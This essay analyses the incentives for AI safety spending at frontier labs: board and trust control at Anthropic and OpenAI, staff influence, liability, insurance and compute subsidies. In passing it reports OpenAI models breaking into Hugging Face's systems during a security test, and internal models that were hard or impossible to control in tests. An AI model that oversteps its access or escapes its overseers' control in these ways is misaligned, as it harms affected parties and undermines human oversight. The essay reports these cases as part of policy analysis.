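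Control over the board matters more, because the board can replace the chief executive. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders share this control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describe the voting terms, and *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (NPR, 2026) explains how the trust could end.

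| Who holds the power at Anthropic | What they control | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | All seven co-founders agree to dissolve it and a majority of voting shareholders approves |
| Co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors | Fewer than three co-founders remain in the joint company for 90 days |

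If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to use their 50.1%, it follows the split among the public shareholders.

The trustees choose their own successors and have no financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of these trustees made a career in AI safety. They might judge well when to overrule a chief executive, but they would depend on Anthropic's own researchers to tell them how dangerous a model was.

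The trust also went months without its board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The seat was still empty in early October, shortly before Anthropic filed to go public.

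Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees, for example over whether to delay a model for two months of tests. This would be difficult, since a single co-founder could block it. But the trust would be weakest if all the founders and most of the staff wanted to release a model, which is also when an independent check would be most useful.

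Founder control removes a penalty for spending on safety, but the founders still need a reason to spend. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that its public shareholders generally can't affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". A Reuters report, republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), described the arrangement as insulating the company's leaders from market forces. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders control most of those at Alphabet, but neither company has a safety mission similar to Anthropic's.

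Anthropic's founders still benefit from growth, even though each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each founder's shares are worth more than $20 billion, so each would keep more than $4 billion at the current price. A higher share price would also make the donations worth more, so even a founder with no interest in personal wealth has a reason to want the price to rise.

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is stricter than Anthropic's. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the operating company's directors. The foundation has a safety committee that can halt a release. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Anthropic's directors have to balance the mission with shareholders' returns.

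However, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so they were mostly overseeing themselves. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's reporting, Altman's allies have filled the board that once had the power to fire him. "The OpenAI Files", a report by two watchdog groups on the company's governance and safety culture, raises similar concerns (Fortune, 2025).

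### Decisions to slow down

Both labs slowed some of their work in 2026. In July, during an internal security test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A month later, OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

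Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. As reasons, it cited the break-in and tests indicating that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools.

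OpenAI was losing a lot of money at the time and needed new investors, so a company in that position can evidently accept some delay. But it acted after an embarrassing break-in, when carrying on as before would also have been risky for the business. No public evidence shows whether the foundation or its safety committee had any part in the decision.

A spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic had also postponed pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow more security work. Management appears to have made this decision too. There is no public case of the trust's directors overruling Anthropic's executives on a release or a budget.

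This is only weak evidence that the trust and the foundation don't matter. Executives who expect directors to object may drop a risky plan before it reaches the board, and outsiders would never hear of it. Outsiders would also hear of no objections if the directors simply approved whatever management proposed.

When Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. That promise omits the condition Mowshowitz found in the prospectus, that the rest of the industry slow down too. In an interview quoted in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei compared AI development to a car that used to go at 60 miles per hour and could now go at 200, and suggested driving at 90. By that analogy, Anthropic would be moving much more slowly than it could, but 50% faster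 than before.

### How much power staff have

OpenAI's board used its main power once, when it fired Altman in November 2023. It said that he had not been consistently candid with it, but did not point to a particular safety decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever and several of the other directors who had removed him left the board.

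The employees had several possible motives. Many admired Altman, and the board had barely explained why it fired him. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and the firing put the sale in doubt. They were able to defeat the board within days because nearly all of them acted together and a rich company was ready to employ them. Their victory did not help safety research, and most of Kahn's sources thought it left the superalignment team worse off.

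Safety researchers' threat to leave is much stronger when the researchers building the models share their concern. A lab that loses the people who train its models is likely to fall behind its rivals, but losing only safety researchers may hardly slow its products, and it removes the people who would have requested compute for safety work. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures from OpenAI after those of Sutskever and Leike, including co-founder John Schulman.

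Resignations can also put pressure on a lab through publicity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and said that the company did not yet have a plan. Amodei published an essay on pacing AI development the same month. Coxon's resignation may have influenced how Amodei framed the essay, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the resignation changed a budget or a release.

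By November, the doubts had spread well beyond the few people who had resigned. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would choose profit over safety.

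Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how many employees hold these views, since Anthropic alone has about 5,300 and people with strong worries are more likely to talk to a journalist. But both companies took the concern seriously in their replies. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

Employees were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. A lab that did this would lose sales but could still use the models to speed up its own research, and Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". A government that rewarded labs for withholding releases could end up paying for this internal use.

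Labs can also make it expensive for staff to speak out. Kahn reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company and let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they did. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Still, several of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their shares.

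### Pay, equity and mission

Labs will pay a lot for the people they want. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and OpenAI soon told staff that it was adjusting their pay. Most researchers never get such an offer. But a good safety researcher often has the skills to build more capable models, so a lab that assigns one to safety gives up far more than a salary. A payroll subsidy would offset only part of that loss.

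Labs pay much of this compensation in shares, which critics argue aligns employees with growth. NPR puts the equity held by Anthropic's employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million per employee, or about $17 million for employees other than the co-founders if the total includes the co-founders' shares, worth at least $140 billion. Holdings differ widely between early and recent hires. A delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost the average employee between $1.7 million and $4.4 million on paper. Tallarita expects stakes of this size to influence how staff think about safety and risk.

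The same wealth can make people more independent. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so the average employee could have taken out millions of dollars. Someone with that much money can resign on principle without worrying about finding another job. OpenAI's staff had less freedom in November 2023, when they could turn many of their shares into cash only through a sale that depended on the company's stability.

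A lab's mission also affects where researchers work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put more weight on safety. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, to continue the same kind of research, and Schulman followed that summer. A lab with a credible mission can recruit people whom a rival would struggle to hire at any salary. These recruits propose safety experiments, ask for chips and complain when managers refuse, so the mission leads to spending that the founders may not have planned.

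This argument is weakened because a lab can recruit people on a promise and disappoint them later. OpenAI's superalignment pledge drew attention and applicants in 2023, but its researchers learned how much compute they would get only after joining. By then, leaving could mean giving up shares. Mission probably does raise safety effort at Anthropic, which has more mission-minded staff to lose, but it is a less dependable influence than one would expect from the number of such recruits.

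At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, employees hold shares in a much larger group. The share price depends on advertising, search or rockets as well as AI, so a delayed model would affect their wealth less than it would at a standalone AI lab. They also have less influence, because a parent company can lose some AI researchers without endangering its main business.

### What outside money would change

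The effect of government or foundation money on these internal arguments depends on how the lab receives it. If an outside funder had offered in 2023 to pay OpenAI for every hour of chip time the superalignment team actually used, the company would have given up income each time it refused the team's request for compute. Leike could have pointed this out at the quarterly review even after Sutskever had lost his influence. To change the decision, the payment would still have had to cover the compute's shadow price, meaning its value to OpenAI in its best alternative use.

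A lab could more easily have used a general safety grant to replace its own spending. Managers who had planned to give the team $20 million of compute could have accepted a $5 million grant, cut their own contribution to $15 million and reported that the team had received everything they planned. Anthropic could do the same, since its safety and capability researchers draw on one pool of chips. A lab that cares about safety may be the most likely to do this, because it has already funded the projects it considers most valuable. A lab that cares less has more unfunded projects, but its managers need a larger payment to approve one.

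Outside money may also change nothing. Some of the people who spoke to Mills thought that nobody yet knew how to control the most advanced models, and a grant can't quickly produce the ideas or experienced researchers needed to do it. If few such researchers are available, labs may just use the money to bid up their pay. A small grant also won't cover the cost of postponing a release.

Some proposals for tax credits cite the superalignment pledge as a reason to subsidise safety compute. The case supports paying for compute that a safety team has received and used, rather than compute that a lab has promised. The funder and the lab would have to agree in advance on which work counts and what total any percentage refers to, and the lab would have to report the compute hours each quarter.

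## Whether losses and limited liability make firms less careful

A subsidy for safety compute changes a lab's plans only if its managers respond to money, and a company that has lost billions for years may not respond as a profitable one would. Economists have two opposing accounts of how losses affect a firm. In one, a firm that is short of cash may cut safety work to save money, and would welcome a subsidy. In the other, investors cover every loss, so the firm can afford the work but has little reason to care about a subsidy. Limited liability is a separate problem because a company cannot lose more than it owns, so even a profitable one may ignore part of the harm that a very large accident would cause.

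### Cash shortages and soft budgets

Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come late. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) points out that safer workplaces save a firm money slowly, through less downtime and fewer lawsuits. Serious accidents are also rare, so managers struggle to show investors what the spending achieved. A firm that needs cash now may therefore reject a safety project that would pay for itself. Suppose a $10 million test would save a lab $15 million over three years. A lab with spare cash would run it, but one that needs the $10 million to pay a supplier this month might not.

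The Hungarian economist János Kornai described the opposite condition in socialist economies, where the state routinely rescued firms that overspent. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, called a firm's budget constraint "soft" when someone else is likely to pay for spending beyond its earnings. The more confident managers are that they will be rescued, the softer the constraint and the less they respond to prices. A $2 million refund on a safety project hardly matters to managers who expect a backer to cover next year's loss, whatever its size.

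Private investors can also create a soft budget constraint. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, apply the idea to market economies and compare it with other cases in which people can't commit themselves in advance. For example, an investor might have put $20 billion into a company that now needs another $5 billion. The company will be worth $8 billion with the money and nothing without it. The investor would like to have threatened to refuse, but is now better off paying. Managers who foresee this have less reason to control costs.

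For years, investors funded OpenAI's losses by buying shares they expected to rise. This made OpenAI look like a company with a soft budget, but the investors weren't rescuing it, and by December 2026 they were hesitating over a $20 billion round. The cash-shortage account now fits OpenAI better than the soft-budget one. Still, a lab that can spend $45 billion more in a year than it takes in can afford a safety team, so a shortage would affect the most expensive work first.

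Neither account fits Anthropic well, because it has plenty of cash and nearly covers its operating costs. Its suppliers may still give it some protection from failure. Broadcom, for example, has so much at stake that it would probably renegotiate rather than let Anthropic fail. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have parents that can absorb their losses, so the parents decide how soft the labs' budgets are.

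Even a lab that expects investors to cover its losses has a fixed number of chips in a given quarter. Its managers may ignore how much money a safety experiment costs and still care about what else they could do with the compute.

### Evidence from workplaces and airlines

Cohn and Wardlaw tested the cash-shortage explanation on American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. They matched government injury records to company accounts, giving them 43,721 annual records from 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 firms. They mainly compared each workplace with itself over time. When the parent company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 cents per dollar of assets, the workplace's injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. For injuries that kept someone off work, the increase was 6.5%.

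Indebted firms may differ from others in ways that also affect injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed firms' cash for outside reasons:

- a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad
- the credit crisis of 2007–08, which hurt firms whose debts were about to fall due
- swings in the oil price, which changed the cash available to oil companies' other businesses

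The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4–11.9%. No single test is conclusive, and the oil test covered only 19 affected firms. But few other explanations could account for the results of all three tests.

Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but the relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Anthropic's large cash balance may therefore be weak evidence of how careful it is. The finding on debt is more worrying for both independent labs, because a compute contract that a lab can't cancel, like debt, requires fixed payments whatever the lab earns.

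Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year, allowing for flight length, experience and conditions that changed over time. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents, equivalent to a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures in the 1980s. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate just includes zero. The estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

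The effect was strongest at small airlines. Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the largest airlines, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because federal inspectors watched them more closely. Frontier labs resemble the large airlines in their access to money but have no equivalent of the aviation inspectors.

Evidence from other samples is more mixed. Cohn and Wardlaw discuss an earlier study in which firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. They note that its sample was small and that a firm can cut spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. An accident was 7% less likely for each 10% by which an airline's performance missed or beat its profit goal. Accidents were most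 likely when an airline was close to its goal, presumably because a small saving could then determine whether it met the goal.

If labs behave the same way, Anthropic might take more risk when it is just short of a revenue target that unlocks money from Google than when it is far from one. Its annual profit or loss would not reveal this pressure. The effects in these studies are mostly below 12%, so poor finances seem to affect safety only modestly in established industries, where firms already know good practice.

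### When a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines firms that could cause more harm than they could pay for. Lawyers call such firms "judgment-proof" because they can't pay the full judgment against them. A firm worth $10 billion with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm imposes an expected loss of $1 billion on others. But a court can take only the $10 billion, so the firm's own expected loss is $100 million.

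The firm will then spend too little on safety. Suppose it could halve the risk, to 0.5%, by spending $60 million. Expected harm to the public would fall by $500 million, but the firm would save only $50 million in expectation, so it would not make the investment.

Shavell's model states this more generally. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *L* the harm and *A* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A firm that is neutral about risk and must pay for any accident it causes minimises *x + p(x)A* instead. When *A* is smaller than *L*, it chooses less care. (Shavell treats care as effort, so it does not use up the assets.)

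The legal rule also affects how careful a firm is. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would count the $60 million measure as proper care under a negligence rule, the firm in the example would adopt it to escape its whole $100 million expected liability. A firm worth only $5 billion would still refuse, since its expected liability would be $50 million. The negligence rule therefore helps most when courts know what proper care is, but frontier AI has little settled practice for them to use.

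Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may also take on too many risky activities. For a lab, this includes deciding whether to train or release a dangerous model at all.

None of this depends on whether the firm makes a profit. Anthropic has roughly $250 billion in hand and could pay for $100 billion of harm despite its losses, while a profitable driller with $1 million in assets could not pay for a $10 million spill. For the biggest labs, the problem arises only in much larger disasters. If a lab worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of harm, it would bear at most a fifth of the cost. If the disaster destroyed the courts or most of the population, the lab might bear none.

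In practice, a lab would probably become unable to pay victims in full at a lower level of damages than its market value suggests, because that value depends on future sales. A disaster that led governments to suspend its models and customers to leave could destroy most of that value before any victim reached court. Anthropic rents its buildings and chips, so it would have few to sell, and victims might have to share what was left with suppliers. OpenAI would be in a weaker position because it would have to raise money from investors just after the disaster. Alphabet has far more to lose, though courts don't automatically make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts.

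Limited liability also makes gambling attractive to a firm near bankruptcy. If one release could save the company, its shareholders would keep the gains if it succeeded and lose only what little remained if it went wrong. Cohn and Wardlaw cite some evidence of this from airlines, where one group of researchers found that debt affected accidents only at carriers whose debts exceeded their assets.

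### The Texas insurance requirement

Requiring firms to insure against the harm they might cause should reduce the problem, and Texas provides an unusually clear test. Thousands of small companies drill for oil and gas there. Before 2001, many could abandon a leaking well, declare bankruptcy and leave the state government to pay for the damage.

In June of that year, the legislature passed a law requiring every producer to hold a bond. Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015) explains that a producer could deposit its own assets with the state or buy a surety bond from an insurer, which would cover environmental costs up to a limit if the producer went out of business. Insurers charged higher premiums to firms with poor safety records or weak finances. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Firms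 couldn't choose their renewal month, so Boomhower could compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of similar firms that did not need them yet.

Boomhower (2019), *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms cut production and caused less environmental damage, while larger firms with better records took over most of that production. The estimates below come from its online appendix.

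| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
|---|---|
| Share of firms leaving the industry in the first year | up 5–7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of firms | down about 5% |
| Abandoned wells per lease, among departing firms | down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | down about 23% |
| Well blowouts | down 69%, or 51% measured against Louisiana |

These effects are far larger than those in the studies of airlines and workplaces. The blowout figure is the least certain because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to firms and had to use statewide totals. There is more specific evidence on rule violations, which fell noticeably among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

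Insurance could still affect companies as large as the frontier labs. In Boomhower's data, a driller was "large" if its revenue exceeded roughly $1 million a year, but what matters is a firm's assets compared with the harm it could cause. A lab worth $1 trillion that could cause $10 trillion of harm would resemble the small drillers in this respect.

A better reason for caution is that part of the improvement in Texas came from bad firms leaving. More than a quarter of the smallest fifth of firms left within the year. There are only a handful of frontier AI labs, so insurers could not improve the industry in this way without closing one of them. Only the effect on firms that stayed in business would carry over to AI, and the totals do not show how large that effect was.

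The bonds were also small. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that Texas holds $565 million in bonds, about 1.5% of the projected $37.9 billion cost of plugging and cleaning up its wells. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that required bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well in 11 of 13 states. The Texas rule left taxpayers facing most of the bill, but it evidently still changed behaviour, perhaps because insurers' checks were enough to keep out the worst operators.

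### Uber and Cruise

Two self-driving car companies are more like the AI labs. Both lost a lot of money, had rich backers and were racing competitors to develop a new technology.

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver was watching a video on a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager.

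Shortage of money is a weak explanation for these choices, because a safety manager and a second operator would have cost very little compared with Uber's company-wide operating loss of about $3 billion in 2018. Managers may have been protecting the unit's budget, or they may have thought the extra precautions unnecessary.

Uber stopped its road tests immediately after the death, about a week before Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. The governor's order can't have caused the halt, although fear of one might have. When Uber returned to public roads in December, it put two operators in each car and left the built-in braking on. In April 2019, Toyota, its supplier Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, so the death evidently had not deterred them. Uber gave up the unit in 2020, while trying to reduce its losses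 during the pandemic.

General Motors owned most of the robotaxi company Cruise and covered its losses of about $2.7 billion in 2023. That October in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise had not made clear to regulators that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

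Cruise then halted its driverless service across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, it cut about a quarter of its staff in December, and GM reduced its planned spending on Cruise for 2024 by about $1 billion. Funding fell only after the regulator had acted and the company's reputation had suffered. GM ended the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident was probably not the only cause.

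Cruise's fines were trivial compared with its losses. It paid $112,500 to a state regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. The total equaled about seven hours of its 2023 losses. The suspension cost Cruise far more because it could not carry passengers in driverless cars in its most important city.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was also losing money in those years, but it kept its permits and expanded in San Francisco while Cruise was off the road. Reliance on a rich parent therefore does not by itself make a company careless. Three companies are too few to show how much each influence matters, but at Uber and Cruise the pressure to improve came from accidents and regulators, and investors reacted late or not at all.

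This pressure is weaker on frontier labs. People notice a car crash within hours and can see whose car it was, while the damage from a misused AI model may take months to trace. A state can also suspend a company's permit to test cars on public roads, but it has less control over a model that a lab uses only internally.

### Mandatory insurance for frontier labs

A judgment-proof lab would not choose to insure itself fully. If the 1% risk in the earlier example were annual, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $1 billion a year. The lab's own expected loss would be only $100 million a year, so nine-tenths of the premium would protect other people. Shavell showed that a firm in this position will buy no cover unless it is risk-averse.

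If the law required full liability cover, the firm would have a financial reason to take care only if the insurer could check its precautions. An insurer that could confirm the $60 million safety measure would cut the premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the firm would adopt it. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the firm had adopted the measure, the premium would be the same either way. The firm would then have no financial reason to adopt it, because its own assets would no longer be at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such a requirement can also shut out firms with few assets whose activities are worthwhile.

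How well mandatory insurance works therefore depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer could fairly easily check whether a lab keeps its model files on secure machines or monitors how customers use its models. It would have more trouble judging whether the lab's tests for dangerous abilities were thorough, or whether managers listened to worried researchers. The lab would also have to let the insurer examine its most valuable secrets.

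Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes the most detailed case for requiring AI labs to carry insurance. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although the company did not fund the research. The major labs would have to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude, but not against routine product failures, for which customers already punish them. A single specialised insurer would cover all these labs, preferably a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each lab would then help pay for the others' disasters and would want the mutual to inspect the others properly. Trout would bar labs from using "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they cover, because these move little of the risk to anyone else.

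Critics doubt that anyone can price such a policy. No AI accident has yet produced a catastrophic insurance claim, so insurers have no record for estimating the odds. If the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster is somewhere between 0.1% and 1%, the fair premium is somewhere between $100 million and $1 billion. An insurer might still reduce risk by offering a fixed discount for precautions it could verify, since it would need only a rough idea of how much each one helped. But labs would then concentrate on the precautions that earned the discount. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have encouraged box-ticking and underpriced policies to win customers.

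Insurers' capital also limits how much they can cover. An insurer with $10 billion that promised to cover a $100 billion disaster would be as judgment-proof as the firm in Shavell's problem. Insurers can spread the risk of car accidents across millions of drivers, but there are only a few frontier labs, and the same flaw could affect several of them at once. A mutual has a similar weakness, because a disaster at one lab might cut the value of all its members just when they had to pay.

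Possible losses from an American nuclear accident exceed what insurers will cover, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides liability among reactor operators and caps it. Private insurers now provide about $500 million of cover for each site. Operators must jointly pay for damage above that amount, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. A similar cap for AI would leave most of a $100 billion disaster uncovered. If the government promised to pay the rest, the labs would have a soft budget constraint for their worst accidents.

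A government could instead require each lab to keep money in reserve for victims. This would avoid having to find a large enough insurer, but the burden would differ greatly between companies. A $50 billion reserve would take about a fifth of the money Anthropic has in hand and would be more than twice what OpenAI was trying to raise in December 2026.

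## What a safety subsidy changes when labs compete

A subsidy makes safety work cheaper for a lab, whereas insurance and reserve rules would make the lab pay for more of the harm it might cause. How much extra safety work the subsidy produces depends on what else the lab could do with the same chips, and competition makes those other uses more valuable. A lab that expects its next model to win customers from a rival will want a large payment before it gives up training time.

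### How a lab divides its compute

Suppose a lab has a fixed number of chips for the next quarter. It can use them either for safety work or for capability research and serving customers. Its managers start with the safety experiments they value most, so each further experiment is worth less to them than the one before. They stop when the next chip would be worth more elsewhere. At that point the last chip is worth the same in both uses, so the lab would gain nothing by moving any.

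In symbols, let *s* be the compute the lab uses for safety, and let *B′(s)* be the value to the lab of one more unit of it, which falls as *s* rises. Let *v* be the shadow price of compute, the value of one more unit in its best other use. The lab chooses *s* so that:

*B′(s) = v*

Now suppose a government refunds a fraction *t* of the contract price *p* for every unit of safety compute. The lab still gives up *v* when it moves a unit into safety, but it gets *tp* back. The condition becomes:

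*B′(s) = v − tp*

A subsidy at rate *t* cuts the opportunity cost of safety compute by the fraction *tp/v*, where *p* is the contract price of compute and *v* is its value to the lab. A 25% subsidy therefore cuts the cost by 25% only if compute is worth exactly its contract price to the lab. If compute is worth three times that price, the cut is just over 8%.

The lab's response also depends on its elasticity, the percentage change in safety compute for each 1% change in the cost of that compute. With an elasticity of −1, the lab keeps its own spending on safety compute constant and uses the whole saving to add more. A lab that starts with 5% of its compute in safety would raise that share to 5% ÷ (1 − *tp/v*). This is about 6.7% if compute is worth its contract price, but about 5.5% if it is worth three times that price.

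| Elasticity | Compute worth half its contract price | Worth its contract price | Worth three times its contract price |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.1% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| −1 | 10.0% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| −2 | 20.0% | 8.9% | 6.0% |

The table shows the safety share after a 25% subsidy for a lab that starts at 5%. The elasticities are assumed, not measured. An elasticity of −1 fits a lab that gains equally from each doubling of its safety compute. If safety knowledge grew with the square root of compute and the lab valued every unit of knowledge equally, the elasticity would be −2. But when compute is scarce, even a lab with an elasticity of −2 raises its safety share by only one percentage point.

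Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, so a 5% safety share would have cost $450 million. If compute was worth its contract price and the elasticity was −1, the subsidy would have raised safety compute to $600 million. The government would have refunded $150 million, or one dollar for each extra dollar of safety compute. If compute was worth three times its contract price, safety compute would have risen by only $41 million and the government would have refunded $123 million, or three dollars for each extra dollar.

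A government therefore gets the least for its money when chips are scarce, as they were in late 2026. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Anthropic had recently paid short-term prices well above its long-term ones. Outsiders don't know how far Anthropic's shadow price exceeds its contract price. A refund based on the short-term market price would follow scarcity more closely, but it would cost more.

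In a slump, the same subsidy could work very well. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, as Gan notes in the paper on compute allocation. If spare chips were worth half their contract price, a 25% subsidy would double the safety share at an elasticity of −1, provided the lab still had researchers to use the chips.

### When customers pay for safety

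Part of *B′(s)*, the value a lab places on safety, comes from its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds its own safety training and competes for consumers.

In the main version of the model, accidents cost the businesses money but not the provider. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. The provider still has a reason to prevent this, because the agency will pay more for an AI model that causes fewer accidents.

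An AI provider may invest too little in safety because it collects only part of what its customers save. Suppose $10 million of extra safety training would save 20 businesses $1 million each. If the provider can recover 40% of those savings through higher fees, it would earn only $8 million, so it rejects the project. The businesses would gain by jointly contributing the missing $2 million, but no one arranges that payment because they negotiate one at a time, after the provider has decided. A subsidy that refunded 25% of the cost would reduce the provider's expense to $7.5 million, and the project would go ahead.

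How the provider charges affects how much it can recover. Tsoy compares a fixed subscription with a fee per token (a small chunk of text). A per-token fee raises a business's cost for every sale, so the business sells less and will pay the provider less overall. With a subscription, the provider earns more and invests more in safety. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, so its pricing is closer to the per-token case.

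A subsidy to the provider can also displace work that customers would have done. If *K* is the amount of safety training a business wants in total, and the provider's training is worth *m* to it, the business adds:

*k = K − m*, or nothing if *m* is already larger than *K*

Suppose a business wants 100 units of safety training. The provider supplies 60, so the business adds 40. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 80, the business cuts its own to 20 and the total stays at 100. The subsidy raises the total only once the provider supplies more than 100 units. Until then, the government would have to subsidise the business itself to raise it.

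Competition leads businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Very strong competition can reduce this investment by leaving businesses less profit to spend on safety.

Tsoy also compares subsidies with fines and with minimum standards that auditors enforce.

| Policy | When it raises total safety | Effect on profits | Cost to government |
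|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy to the provider | When customers no longer add safety training of their own | Increase | Subsidy payments |
| Subsidy to customers | When customers still add their own | Increase | Subsidy payments |
| Minimum standard with audits | When the standard exceeds existing practice | Decrease if the standard is strict | Administration |
| Higher fines for accidents | When firms can reduce accidents by investing more | Decrease | Administration |

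A strict standard could make businesses stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market, but a moderate standard for the provider can raise combined profits because one round of training benefits every customer. Audits look cheap partly because Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. In practice, an auditor or an official checking a subsidy claim would have as much trouble judging a lab's safety work as an insurer would. A fine requires only that someone detect the accident and trace it to the firm responsible.

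The model fits Anthropic better than Google, which is partly its own customer. Google keeps the full benefit when its own products cause fewer accidents, so it has less need of a subsidy for work that reduces them.

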